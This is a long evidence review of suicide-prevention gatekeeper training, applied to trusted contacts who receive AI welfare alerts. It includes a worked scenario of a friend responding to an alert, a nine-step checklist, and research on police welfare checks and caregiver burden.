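In Wyman's trial, more than three-quarters of the staff did not report asking a student about suicide in any survey. The training brought no benefit on this measure for 87% of staff, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked students about suicide or distress before the course. Training also had no effect on how often staff asked students about distress or how often students came to them with problems.

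Wyman and colleagues had set out two theories of how gatekeepers might work. Under the first, suicidal students show warning signs, so the more adults who know the signs, the more students they will find. Under the second, many students hide their distress, and adults find out only if they already have a relationship in which the student will talk. The results fit the second theory better. Staff were more likely to have referred students for help a year later if students already confided in them or if they asked students about distress. Gains in knowledge and attitudes did not predict which staff made referrals.

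The low numbers partly reflect a lack of opportunity, so it would be unfair to call the other staff failures. A teacher who meets no suicidal student in six months has no reason to use the training, and some may meet one without realising it.

Later research found the same gap between intending to help and helping. In *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention*, Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues (2024) pooled 43 studies with 21,720 participants. Straight after training, people's intention to step in had risen by an effect size of 1.03, but their helping rose by only 0.33 at short-term follow-up and 0.22 at longer follow-up. These figures compare people with themselves before training, so some of the change might have happened anyway, and Spafford and colleagues warned that the quality of the studies was low.

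*Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* (Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with a stricter comparison, in which the control group took a suicide prevention module without the gatekeeper skills. Participants who learned the skills felt better prepared and held less stigmatising attitudes than the control group, but were no more likely to use the skills and knew no more about suicide.

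Some studies are more encouraging. *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program Encompassing Both Student and Teacher Training* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022) found that trained staff in German secondary schools had more conversations with students in need and were better at counselling them. The researchers had only 12 schools and alternated them between the groups instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the schools could account for some of this. Still, the study suggests that a course focused on how to hold the conversation can change what people do.

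### Why confidence may not help the person at risk

Even a confident helper depends on the other person being willing to talk. In a survey by Wyman's team, only 18% of students who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a school counsellor if overwhelmed by life, compared with 38% of other students. Those who had attempted suicide were also about half as likely as the others to believe that a counsellor could help. Training counsellors does little to reduce this reluctance among students.

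A trained helper also needs somewhere to send the person. QPR's founder acknowledges in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* (Quinnett, 2023) that gatekeeper courses depend on mental health services that are often short of staff or don't exist. A friend may ask about suicide, get an honest answer, and then have to support the person through a month's wait for an appointment.

Other worries can stop people from acting even when they know what to do. Researchers at Indiana University's Irsay Institute found that concern about legal liability discouraged 36% of Indiana school staff from asking a distressed student about suicidal thoughts. A friend is more likely to fear saying the wrong thing or losing the friendship. A course that explains the warning signs does little to reduce these fears.

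### How the people they help are doing

The best summary of the evidence on Mental Health First Aid is *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health*, a 2023 Cochrane review by Richardson and colleagues. It found 21 randomised trials with 22,604 participants. Only three, with 3,939 participants, could be used to compare people's mental health six to 12 months later with that of people in groups without the training.

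The pooled odds ratio was 0.88, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.28. That range includes a useful benefit, no effect and a moderate harm. Cochrane judged all three results to be at high risk of bias and found no published data on adverse effects, or on whether anyone used mental health services more at six to 12 months. More than 20 trials have therefore left the most important question open, but the review doesn't show that Mental Health First Aid fails.

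People involved with the course objected. *Mental health first aid training works*, a University of Melbourne article in Pursuit, argued that such talk could mislead the public about well-researched benefits and put people off valuable training. Mental Health First Aid Australia, which runs the courses, pointed out that the effect on mental health is much harder to measure, because researchers would have to collect information from the people trainees had helped. A post on Cochrane's blog, Evidently Cochrane, replied in effect that researchers should do this, since many ideas that sounded good have turned out to be useless or harmful.

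Cochrane has the better argument. People take these courses to help others, not to score well on a questionnaire, and *Mental Health First Aid*, an earlier review of how trainees behave, also noted that little was known about the effects on those receiving the help. But these effects are hard to study, because a person trained at work might help a colleague, a cousin and a stranger on a train, and researchers can't easily find any of them.

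One way round this is to train people when we already know whom they are likely to help. Morgan, Fischer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Does Mental Health First Aid training improve the mental health*, a randomised trial with parents and their own teenagers. The same approach would suit AI welfare alerts because each Trusted Contact is linked to one particular person. If both agreed, a company could ask them how things went.

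### Suicide attempts and deaths

The Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE) trial, published by the psychiatrist Danuta Wasserman and her colleagues in 2015, tested whether QPR reduces suicide attempts. The researchers randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European countries, with just over 11,000 pupils, to one of four groups. In the first, teachers and other school staff took QPR. In the second, pupils attended Youth Aware of Mental Health, a mental health programme with role-play. In the third, professionals screened pupils. The fourth was a control group.

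After a year, QPR had made no significant difference to pupils' suicide attempts or severe suicidal thoughts, while the programme for pupils had roughly halved the number of new cases of both. These results weaken the case that training the adults around someone is enough, although they are not direct evidence about friends and relatives. Santana is more positive in *Effective approaches to suicide prevention in schools*, which summarises a 2023 meta-analysis as showing that gatekeeper training benefits students as well as staff. The SEYLE results give little support for such a benefit to students in terms of suicide attempts.

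Comparisons of US counties have produced much better results. The federal Garrett Lee Smith programme funds youth suicide prevention by states and tribes, and gatekeeper training is the activity grantees have used most often. In *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* (2015), Christine Walrath and colleagues compared counties that held the training with similar counties that did not. In the year after training, the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 was 1.33 deaths per 100,000 lower in the counties with training.

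*Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) used a national survey to compare suicide attempts in 466 counties that had the programme with those in 1,161 that did not. In the year after the programme, the counties that had it saw 4.9 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.0). On that estimate, the programme may have prevented more than 79,000 attempts.

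The benefits faded, and the study of attempts found no difference beyond the first year. In *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*, Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues (2019) estimated that counties with a single year of activity had 0.9 fewer youth suicides per 100,000 one year later and 1.1 fewer after two years. The two-year estimate for rural counties was 2.4 fewer. They found no significant evidence of a reduction three or more years after the activities had stopped.

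Continuing the programme for longer should help, but how much is uncertain. ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects*, a summary by a British child mental health association, reports 3.32 fewer deaths per 100,000 over four years in places with one year of the programme, and 13.3 fewer over seven years in places with four consecutive years. The second figure is four times the first, as are both ends of its confidence interval, so it looks like the one-year estimate multiplied by four, which assumes that each extra year does as much good as the first.

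### Why the trials and county studies disagree

The county studies did not test gatekeeper training alone, because the grants also paid for screening, crisis hotlines, mental health education and better links to services. QPR might therefore have contributed a great deal to the fall in deaths or almost nothing. In an interview about the findings, *Youth Suicide Can Be Decreased With Comprehensive Prevention Program*, Walrath (2015) said the research was not well suited to showing which components worked better than others.

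The counties also weren't chosen at random. Counties that apply for a grant may have more motivated officials, who might have done other useful things too. The researchers matched counties on many characteristics, including earlier suicide rates. They also checked adult suicides and other deaths among young people, which the programme shouldn't have changed, and found no difference. A general improvement in local health or wealth is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something that helped only young people, such as more school counsellors, could still explain the result.

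Sample size may explain more of the disagreement than either of these. The county study's fall in attempts was 4.9 per 1,000, almost the same as the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% in the earlier example, where a trial of alerts needed about 10,800 people in each group. SEYLE began with about 2,800 pupils in each group, and needed more than the formula suggests because pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another. It could detect a programme that halved attempts, but could easily have missed a benefit as large as the county study's.

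An effect on deaths is even harder to detect. If 8 in every 100,000 young people died by suicide each year, and training lowered that number by 1.33, the same formula would require about 6.5 million people in each group. Wyman's schools had 55,000 students altogether. With half of them in trained schools, an effect of that size would prevent about one death every three years, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

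So SEYLE and the county studies can both be right. Community-wide programmes probably do prevent some suicides for a year or two, and training school staff in QPR probably contributes modestly to that at best. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary of the 2015 study of deaths, *The impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*, mentions the researchers' speculation that gatekeepers may do most good where professional help is scarce or people are reluctant to use it. That would be odd if gatekeepers helped only by referring people on. If the speculation is right, the conversation itself may help, which would be encouraging for friends who have nowhere obvious to send someone.

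### Practice, and how fast the skills fade

Most studies ask trained people what they would do, but Wendi Cross and her colleagues observed them in simulated conversations. They trained school staff and parents in QPR, and randomly chose half to practise with role-play as well. Each participant then had a five- to ten-minute conversation with an actor playing a distressed young person, who gave increasingly clear signs of trouble. Raters scored videos of these conversations on how well the participant listened, asked about suicide, encouraged the young person to get help and suggested where to go.

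The NREPP entry reports that people who had practised scored higher overall and communicated better than those who had not. Three months later, both groups' overall skills had fallen, as had their scores for asking directly about suicide and for making a referral. Over the same period, parents and non-clinical staff kept their gains in knowledge and confidence. This is the clearest evidence that a contact may feel confident without being competent.

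The loss was greatest in skills that feel awkward. Many people listen to a friend every week, but hardly anyone outside a clinic regularly asks, "Are you thinking about suicide?" One rehearsal is unlikely to make that question easy for years.

Other follow-ups also found that confidence outlasts the other effects of training. *The long-term efficacy of suicide prevention gatekeeper training*, a systematic review, found that confidence and knowledge held up best, though knowledge declined somewhat over an average of about six months. In four of the seven studies that tracked attitudes, they had returned to their starting level after an average of less than five months. Holmes and Clacy, in *Effectiveness of suicide prevention gatekeeper training*, followed members of the public for a year after a course called SafeTALK. Participants still knew more and felt more capable than before the course,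 but they were as reluctant to step in as before.

A short refresher may not be enough to restore lost skills. In Wyman's trial, half of the trained staff took a refresher of about 30 minutes some months after training, and it made no difference to the results. Repeating the slides is unlikely to help people who lost a skill through lack of practice.

### Being told about a risk instead of noticing it

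Much of a gatekeeper course teaches people to notice that something is wrong. When the system works, an AI welfare alert does this for the contact, which changes how useful the rest of the training is.

For a person at risk to get useful help from a layperson, that layperson has to learn of the risk, ask about it, get an honest answer and then find support that does some good. The chance of all four is:

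chance of useful help = *learn* × *ask* × *honest answer* × *support*

In an invented example, a gatekeeper notices 20% of the people at risk, asks 40% of those about suicide, gets an honest answer from half of the people they ask, and finds useful support for half of those who answer honestly. Only 2% of people at risk get useful help this way. If training raises the share they ask from 40% to 60%, the total rises to 3%.

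If a contact takes the gatekeeper's place and alerts catch 72% of people at risk, as in the earlier worked example, 7.2% get useful help without training and 10.8% with it, with the other figures unchanged. This gain of 3.6 points is more than three times what the same improvement in asking achieves with gatekeepers, because fewer people at risk are missed at the start. Training may therefore help contacts more than the weak results for gatekeepers suggest.

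In Wyman's trial, training worked best for staff who were already having these conversations with students. A friend chosen by the person at risk is more likely to have that kind of relationship with them than a randomly selected teacher. The person has also shown some willingness to involve the friend, whereas many students told Wyman's team that they wouldn't talk to a counsellor.

But school staff had far more support than a contact would. Cobb County had run a suicide prevention plan since 1987. A teacher worried about a student could go to a counsellor in the same school with more advanced training, and local providers offered rapid mental health evaluations. A contact has a message, a link to advice and whatever else they can find. If having less support halves the chance of finding useful help, the 10.8% in the example falls to 5.4%, which is lower than an untrained contact would achieve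 with a school's resources.

The alert can also make the person less likely to answer honestly. A friend who rings because a company sent a message has to deal with whatever the person feels about that company, whereas a teacher who asks gently about a bad week may seem kind. Gatekeeper courses don't teach people how to explain an alert or what to do when the person insists the software was wrong. Anyone designing a course for contacts would need to write that part from scratch.

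### What a short guide can replace

In the earlier worked example, a contact got an alert only about once every 15 years on average. If every contact were trained in advance, most of the training would go unused, and people would forget much of it before they needed it. A guide sent with the alert is a sensible alternative.

QPR's wallet card reminds people of the steps and where to refer someone, and a guide linked in an alert could do the same. The guide can supply most of what a contact would otherwise have to remember, such as the number of a crisis line, the fact that asking about suicide is safe, and some words to open with. Reading this information when the alert arrives is probably better than having learned it in a class two years earlier.

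Short online teaching can work, too. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of Adolescent Suicide Prevention E-Learning Modules for Gatekeepers*, Ghoncheh and colleagues tested eight modules that took five to ten minutes each. Gatekeepers' knowledge and confidence rose and were still higher three months later. But these gatekeepers were professionals who could work through the modules calmly, and the whole set takes at least 40 minutes. A contact who has just learned that a friend may be suicidal will probably read for two or three minutes and may not take in much beyond the first few lines, so the guide should begin with a sentence the contact can say or send immediately.

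A guide can supply the question, but it doesn't replace practice, because the contact still has to ask someone they love and respond to an answer the guide doesn't include. A guide also does little for people who would rather not ask at all. Even training reduced reluctance only slightly in Wyman's trial, with an effect size of 0.29, and the SafeTALK study found no lasting change.

It would make sense for a friend to spend ten minutes practising the hardest question aloud when they accept the role, and for the guide to remind them of everything else when an alert arrives. Some courses take far longer. In *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024) set out to test an eight-session programme in 84 Chinese schools, with case demonstrations, role-plays and group discussion. Few friends would agree to that much training just to be listed as a contact in a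 settings menu. Ten minutes might be too little to help, but the smaller trial of contacts suggested earlier could test that.

### Practising with a simulated person

Practice with another person is expensive. Cross's team needed trained actors, a protocol for them to follow and raters to watch the videos. That is manageable for a study but not for a feature that anyone with a ChatGPT account can switch on.

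Simulations still seem worthwhile, partly because they show people what they can't yet do. *A systematic review of the impact of Mental Health First Aid* covered 26 studies of healthcare students in seven countries. In courses that included them, simulations tended to reinforce knowledge and raise confidence, and they exposed a gap between the skills students thought they had and the skills they showed. The gap might be wider for a friend who has never discussed suicide with anyone, since healthcare students have chosen a career that requires these skills.

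A chatbot could play the distressed friend at almost no cost, at any hour and as often as the contact liked. The contact could stumble over the question in private, which may suit people who would hate to role-play in front of a class. It could also play a friend who is furious about the alert or laughs it off, conversations that existing courses leave out.

The main danger is that the simulated friend would be too easy to help. Chatbots tend to be agreeable, and one that confides everything after a single kind question would teach contacts to expect the same openness from a real person. When the real friend says "I'm fine, leave it", the contact might give up sooner than someone who had never practised. In a good simulation, the friend would sometimes refuse to talk, and the alert would sometimes be a false alarm.

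Practice could also upset people, especially anyone who has lost a friend or relative to suicide, so it should be optional and easy to stop. A company that offers it shouldn't judge it by whether contacts say they feel more confident, because they almost certainly will. It could instead use Cross's method and have a sample of contacts talk to a trained actor three months later. Raters who don't know which contacts practised would then score the conversations.

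## What the contact can do after an alert arrives

Suppose Dana gets an alert one evening about her friend Leo. She agreed to be his trusted contact five months ago and has had no training. OpenAI tells contacts that they don't need perfect words and recommends a calm, direct and caring check-in, in private if possible, but it doesn't tell them how quickly to act. Dana can't tell from the alert whether Leo was typing ten minutes ago or yesterday, so she should assume it was recent and call him now.

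OpenAI's guidance is mostly sensible, but it draws on expert advice, and nobody has tested it on people who have just received an alert. There is fairly good evidence for asking directly about suicide, but little for almost anything else Dana might do this evening.

### Why people close to a crisis often do nothing

The contact may be tempted to wait until morning. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 31 relatives, friends and colleagues of 14 people in England and Wales who had died by suicide. Those who died were aged 18 to 34, and none had been in contact with specialist mental health services in the previous year. With hindsight, nearly everyone interviewed could name warning signs, such as withdrawal, sudden rages or talk of death. But they had also seen reassuring signs, which the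 researchers call countersigns, such as the person going to work, joking with friends, making plans or saying "I'm OK, mum". One man had told a friend several times that he was going to kill himself, but always with a smile.

Even people who knew something was badly wrong often held back. One man's colleague thought he wanted privacy. A father worried about getting in the way of his son's independence, and a sibling feared hearing "stay out of my life". One man had promised his partner he wouldn't speak to her mother. He kept the promise and regretted it: "I had an awful lot to lose and I ended up losing it anyway." Others, including some who worked in the health sector, didn't know where to find help.

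All 14 people in this study died, so it can't show how often friends with the same fears stepped in and helped. Bereaved people also search their memories for clues and may want to excuse themselves, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge. Still, some of these fears are common. Nicholas, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues surveyed 3,002 Australian adults for *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping* (2020). About 30% thought that asking someone about suicide might start them thinking about it, and a similar share feared that trying to help could make things worse. Respondents who had supported a possibly suicidal friend or relative also reported whether they had asked about suicidal thoughts, a plan and the means to carry it out. Those who feared planting the idea had asked, on average, about half a question fewer out of the three.

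An alert removes some of these barriers but not others.

| Barrier | What the alert changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed signals | Dana knows that a reviewer found the conversation worrying | Leo may sound cheerful, and it may be a false alarm |
| Fear of intruding | Leo chose Dana and switched the alerts on | He may have forgotten, or regret it |
| A promise of secrecy | Dana learned of the risk without promising Leo anything | She has to decide whom else to tell |
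| Not knowing where to turn | She has a link to advice | She may not know what help exists near Leo |
| Fear of losing the friendship | Very little | Leo may be angry |
| Fear of getting drawn in | Nothing | Dana may have troubles of her own |

Above all, the alert gives Dana a reason to ring Leo. A friend who has only noticed that he is quiet can spend weeks wondering whether to mention it.

### 8.45 p.m.: no answer

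If Leo's phone goes to voicemail, OpenAI suggests trying another way to reach Leo, then considering whether another trusted person could check in. If Dana thinks Leo is in immediate danger, she should call the emergency services straight away.

She texts him, "I got the ChatGPT alert and I'm thinking of you. Can you ring me, or just send one word so I know you're safe?" She is honest about why she is getting in touch, and he can reply even if he can't face a conversation. Ten minutes later she tries him again, then phones Priya, a friend who lives near him.

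Dana doesn't need to forward the alert, but she should tell Priya that the worry is about suicide, because Priya may soon be alone with Leo. Owens and colleagues argue that sharing concerns early lets people check their hunches and find the confidence to act. Friends are free to share information that an employer might withhold. In the interviews, a father kept asking his son's employer for news, but the employer wouldn't tell him that his son had been off sick for months.

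Priya remembers that Leo plays football on Tuesdays, which may well explain the missed call. But one mother in the study had explained away her son's silence by telling herself he had probably gone to Lanzarote again. Dana and Priya should accept the innocent explanation only up to a fixed time, and they agree that Priya will go to Leo's flat if neither has heard from him by 9.15.

### 9.10 p.m.: asking about suicide

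Leo rings back and says he is just tired. Dana tells him about the alert and asks, "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?"

That question is one of OpenAI's examples. It is better than the first on the list, "Have you been thinking about hurting yourself?", because someone who injures themselves without wanting to die could truthfully answer yes, and Dana would still not know whether they were thinking about suicide.

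Reviews give her good reason to ask. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies comparing people whom researchers had asked about suicide or self-injury with people they hadn't. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, but said more high-quality trials were needed to settle the question. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 articles, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, also found no significant harm. For parents who receive alerts, the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study in which younger children were questioned repeatedly.

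*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found small benefits across 18 studies. Suicidal ideation fell slightly (effect size 0.13) after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The questions may not have caused the drop, because people who are doing badly when a study begins often improve anyway.

The people asking in these studies were mostly researchers, not frightened friends, and no review tested asking after an alert. But if the alert is right, Leo has already raised suicide, so the fear of planting the idea makes little sense. If it is a false alarm, asking will probably just lead to an awkward minute. Dana may still find the question hard to ask.

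### Listening before solving

Leo says yes, some nights. OpenAI advises contacts to let the person talk at their own pace, ask open questions and avoid rushing into solutions. Dana asks what the hardest part has been lately, then mostly stays quiet.

*How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury?*, a study of psychiatric outpatients in Singapore, offers some support for this. Young people described professionals who hurried to fix their behaviour and overlooked how they felt. Some who had met unhelpful reactions from friends or relatives were less willing to seek support again. These patients were describing self-injury without suicidal intent, so the findings apply only loosely here. Dana may be relieved to learn from Stay Alive, a British suicide prevention resource, that her main task is to help Leo talk and to understand how he feels, not to persuade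 him to live.

OpenAI also warns against using guilt, such as telling Leo to think how much his death would hurt everyone. However, in *What Interrupts Suicide Attempts in Men*, men most often said that the thought, or a reminder, of what their suicide would do to their family kept them safe. OpenAI's advice still seems right for a friend on the phone. A man who thinks of his daughter and decides to wait has found his own reason, but someone who already feels like a burden may hear a friend's reminder as another accusation. Dana can ask Leo what has kept him going so far and let him decide whether to bring up his family.

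### How soon, and what is within reach

Dana then asks Leo whether he is thinking of doing anything tonight or soon. He says he has thought about how he would do it, but he isn't going to do anything tonight.

OpenAI's guidance for contacts omits a useful step, which is to keep anything the person might use to hurt themselves out of reach. The US crisis line includes this step in its advice to counsellors who take calls from worried friends. One reason for it is that suicidal thoughts can change quickly, as *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes. The worst hours may pass while those things are out of reach for a few days.

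Dana can ask Leo, without needing details, whether there is anything in the flat he would feel safer without, and whether Priya could look after it for a while. He has to agree. Nobody should try to take anything from him by force. If he is holding something and threatening to use it, Dana should call the emergency services.

### What a crisis line does for a worried friend

Dana asks Leo whether it would help to call a crisis line together, another of OpenAI's suggestions. She could also call without him. In the United States, the number is 988. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025) reports that its network of more than 200 centres also answers people who call, text or chat because they are worried about someone else. In the UK, the number for Samaritans is 116 123.

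Gould, Lake and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 172 calls to six US centres about someone the counsellor judged to be at imminent risk. Under the lifeline's guidance, the counsellor first asks what the caller knows and how they know it, then coaches them on how to talk to the person, and may set up a three-way call. If the caller can't or won't do more, the counsellor can contact the person directly. Counsellors call the emergency services only for imminent danger that nothing else will resolve.

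On all but one of the calls, the counsellor or the caller took or agreed to take some action. On 48 calls, counsellors brought in a mobile outreach team, which can assess someone in person or by phone. Callers agreed to keep watch on the person in 18 cases, to speak with them in 13 and to take them to hospital in 12. Counsellors contacted the person only four times, so Dana would probably still need to help Leo after the call.

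The helpline will also be more useful to Dana after she has talked to Leo. More than a third of the callers in the study had learned of the risk face to face, and many others from texts or phone calls. At 8.40 Dana knew only that suicide had come up, so a counsellor could have coached her on what to say but could have judged very little about Leo.

It is unclear whether these calls prevent suicides. The counsellors reported on their own calls, and the researchers couldn't follow up the people at risk. In *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities*, Baxter (2026) reports that Richard McKeon, a co-author of the study, still wanted centres to have data on what happens after someone contacts 988. Gould and colleagues also describe a 2005 Quebec study in which 131 relatives and friends of suicidal men each took part in one of four support programmes. The men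 had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts after all four programmes. That is encouraging, but the study compared the programmes with one another, so the men might have improved without any of them.

Calling together is probably better if Leo is willing. Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025) reports that 88% of callers in a follow-up study said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. People can't really know what they would have done otherwise, but this is a strong endorsement. Having Leo on the line may also make a police visit less likely. Counsellors or callers contacted emergency services on 58% of the calls in Gould's study, compared with about 46% in earlier research on people at imminent risk who rang for themselves. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a counsellor who can speak to the person at risk can try to reduce the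 danger during the call.

If Leo is afraid the line will send someone to his door, Dana can tell him this is unusual. Scientific American mentions a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues to be rare. The much higher percentages above apply only to calls about people in imminent danger.

### 10.15 p.m.: agreeing the next step

Leo speaks to a counsellor while Dana listens. Afterwards he agrees that Priya will stay the night, and that Dana will ring at eight and help him make an appointment with his doctor.

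OpenAI advises contacts to finish with a plan to check in again. A fixed time is better than "call me if you need anything", which would leave Leo to decide at his lowest point that he was worth the trouble. They should also agree on what Dana will do if he doesn't pick up at eight, which in this case is to ring Priya.

The appointment may help more than further late-night talks. People interviewed for *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping* said that practical help and having company at appointments steadied them. Many of the men and families in the study of interrupted attempts were unhappy with the services they used, but the families felt that professionals eased the immediate pressure on them.

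### When to call the emergency services

OpenAI tells contacts to call the emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, has a plan to harm themselves or can't stay safe, or if the contact feels unsafe. Following this advice literally, Dana would have called about Leo, because he had thought about how he would harm himself.

Crisis counsellors don't involve the emergency services every time someone has a suicide plan. In Gould and colleagues' study, someone contacted the emergency services on 81% of calls about an attempt in progress, 75% of calls about a person who meant to act within a few hours, and 23% of calls about a person with a longer time frame. More than a third of the people with a plan got help without the emergency services. Nobody knows whether those decisions were right, but they suggest that how soon someone might act matters more than whether they have a plan.

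An untrained friend should be quicker to call emergency services than an experienced counsellor would be. If Leo had already hurt himself, Dana should call immediately. She should also call if he meant to act within hours and couldn't agree to stay safe. The same applies if she couldn't reach him and had a specific reason for alarm, such as a goodbye message. In less clear cases, a crisis line can help her decide.

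The call may lead to a welfare check, which police usually carry out in the United States. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) estimated that US police shot 1,769 people a year between 2015 and 2020, killing 55% of them. According to Vanderbilt University's *Analyzing police shootings, public safety and policy* (2024), about 23% of the victims had behavioural health needs, such as symptoms of mental illness, which works out to roughly 400 people a year.

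Medical Xpress (2024) reports that, among incidents in which police shot someone, calls to check on a person's well-being were 74% more likely to be associated with a fatal injury than responses to shots already fired. The figure leaves out checks in which police shot no one, so it doesn't measure the risk of requesting a check. The risk of a shooting on any single check is probably very small, but it is much higher if the person has a weapon, and Dana should tell the dispatcher if she knows of one.

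Fear and humiliation are more common harms. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one participant said police had jumped on them, beaten them and handcuffed them, but that two other officers had spoken to them "like a vulnerable, scared person". Most accounts of ambulance crews were positive. *Developing Community Co-designed Scenario-Based Training for Police Mental Health Crisis Response* summarises a study in which most people with mental illness said police had treated them fairly in recent contacts, but most had also experienced force at some time, and a third of them thought it excessive. Black and Latino people face a higher risk of trauma and fatal encounters, according to *Intersecting harms*, a review of firearm suicide among young people.

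A check can also end in a hospital stay against the person's will. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied what happens to people after doctors assess them for involuntary hospitalisation. In cases where doctors might disagree, admission nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over three months, raising it by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of 1.1% (*FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*). This finding doesn't apply to people whom almost any doctor would admit, who are the people a friend has most reason to call about.

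Not calling the police can be worse. A mother whose son died told Owens and colleagues that a friend hadn't called the police because her son was terrified of compulsory detention. Nobody can know whether a call would have saved him, but fear of what the police might do is not a good enough reason to leave someone alone in immediate danger.

Dana can reduce the harm a welfare check might do by asking for an ambulance, a mobile crisis team or officers with mental health training, where these exist. She can also explain that the concern is suicide and arrange for Priya to meet whoever comes. The check may still fail, because officers may knock, get no answer and leave. Lexipol, an American police-training company, says courts have repeatedly found that officers shouldn't force contact with a suicidal person if nobody else is at risk.

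### When the evening goes differently

Leo might have denied everything. In the earlier worked example, 84% of alerts were correct. Suppose half of the people behind correct alerts would deny everything to a friend, and 95% of those behind false alarms would too. After a denial, the chance that the alert was correct is still about 73%. Dana shouldn't interrogate him, and OpenAI advises respecting the person's choice not to talk if the contact believes they can stay safe for now. But she should ring again the next day whatever he says, partly because his answer may change.

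If Leo is furious, Dana doesn't have to defend OpenAI. She can say she rang because she cares about him and would rather he was angry with her than alone. He may be afraid of what she will do next, since fear of coercive treatment also discourages people from seeking professional help. It helps to tell him she wants to make decisions with him. She shouldn't promise secrecy, because she might have to break that promise within the hour.

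A physical check is much harder to arrange when the contact and the person at risk live in different countries, and there is little research on this situation. In Gould's study, the caller and the person at risk were usually in the same area. An emergency number normally connects to services where the caller is, so a contact abroad needs a full international number for the police or ambulance service in the person's city. The best time to find it, and to ask for a neighbour's number, is when the contact accepts the role.

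Some contacts will sleep through the alert. Someone who reads it at seven in the morning should ring the person straight away and say they have only just seen it. The alert's reminder that contacts aren't responsible for the person's safety may be some comfort, but it doesn't determine their legal responsibility.

A contact who is ill or in crisis should pass the alert to someone who can act, and say plainly that it is about suicide. They can also ring a crisis line for themselves. Asking to be removed as a contact won't help that night, because OpenAI's support team can take up to a week to do it, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. More alerts may arrive until then, so a contact who is stepping down should also tell the person at risk directly.

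### Checklist for the contact

1. Call the emergency services at once if the person has hurt themselves, may act within hours and can't stay safe, or is out of reach and you have a specific reason to fear immediate danger.
2. Otherwise, ring them now. If they don't answer, text them about the alert and ask for a one-word reply.
3. Set a time limit, then ask someone nearby to go round.
4. Ask, "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?"
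5. Listen before you suggest anything.
6. Ask whether they might act today or soon.
7. Ask what they would feel safer without, and agree who will look after it.
8. Offer to call a crisis line together, or call one yourself for advice.
9. Agree when you will next speak, and what you will do if they don't answer.

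## The burden on the contact and how to reduce it

Dana's first evening ended with a plan for the next morning, but supporting someone who has been suicidal can go on for months. Relatives who do this often describe exhaustion and constant worry. By contrast, most volunteers whom an app sends to a stranger's cardiac arrest say afterwards that it didn't affect them. A contact's experience probably falls between the two and depends largely on whether the alert leads to one difficult evening or a long period of care. Nobody appears to have published a study of people who received an AI welfare alert, so we don't yet know how they cope.

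### Measuring caregiver burden

*Caregiving Situation as a Predictor of Subjective Caregiver Burden* describes the distinction Hoenig and Hamilton introduced between objective and subjective burden. Objective burden is what caring visibly takes up, such as time and money. Subjective burden is how the carer feels about it. If Dana spends two hours on the phone and then lies awake until four wondering what she missed, her subjective burden is greater than her objective burden.

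Many researchers use the Zarit Burden Interview, a questionnaire by the psychologist Steven Zarit and his colleagues, to measure the burden on carers. Most of its 22 questions are about how often the carer has a particular feeling. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 88. Researchers typically call a total of 21 to 40 a mild burden, 41 to 60 moderate and anything higher severe.

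*Informal Caregiver Burnout* notes that "burden" can mean physical, emotional, social or financial consequences depending on the writer, and that some researchers measure burden but report their results as burnout. Zarit designed his questions for people with a continuing caring role, so a contact who had one terrible night and slept badly for a week might get a very low score. The questionnaire would suit someone still helping three months later, but a study of the first week would need a measure of acute distress.

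### Caring for someone after a suicide attempt

*Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors* (Maple, Wayland and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 435 Australians who were supporting someone after a suicide attempt or had done so in the previous ten years. Their average score on the Zarit burden scale was 47.2 out of 84, instead of the usual 88, because the researchers left out one question by mistake. On the full scale that is about 49, a moderate burden. If the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of these carers would have had a severe burden.

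That is well above the average for people who care for someone with depression. *Caregiver burden among caregivers of patients with depression* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies and found an average score of 38 out of 88. A suicide attempt may well make caring harder, but the two samples are very different. Maple's team recruited through a mental health charity, and nine in ten of their participants were women. Carers who were struggling may also have been more likely to respond. Most of the studies Huang's team pooled took place in Chinese hospitals.

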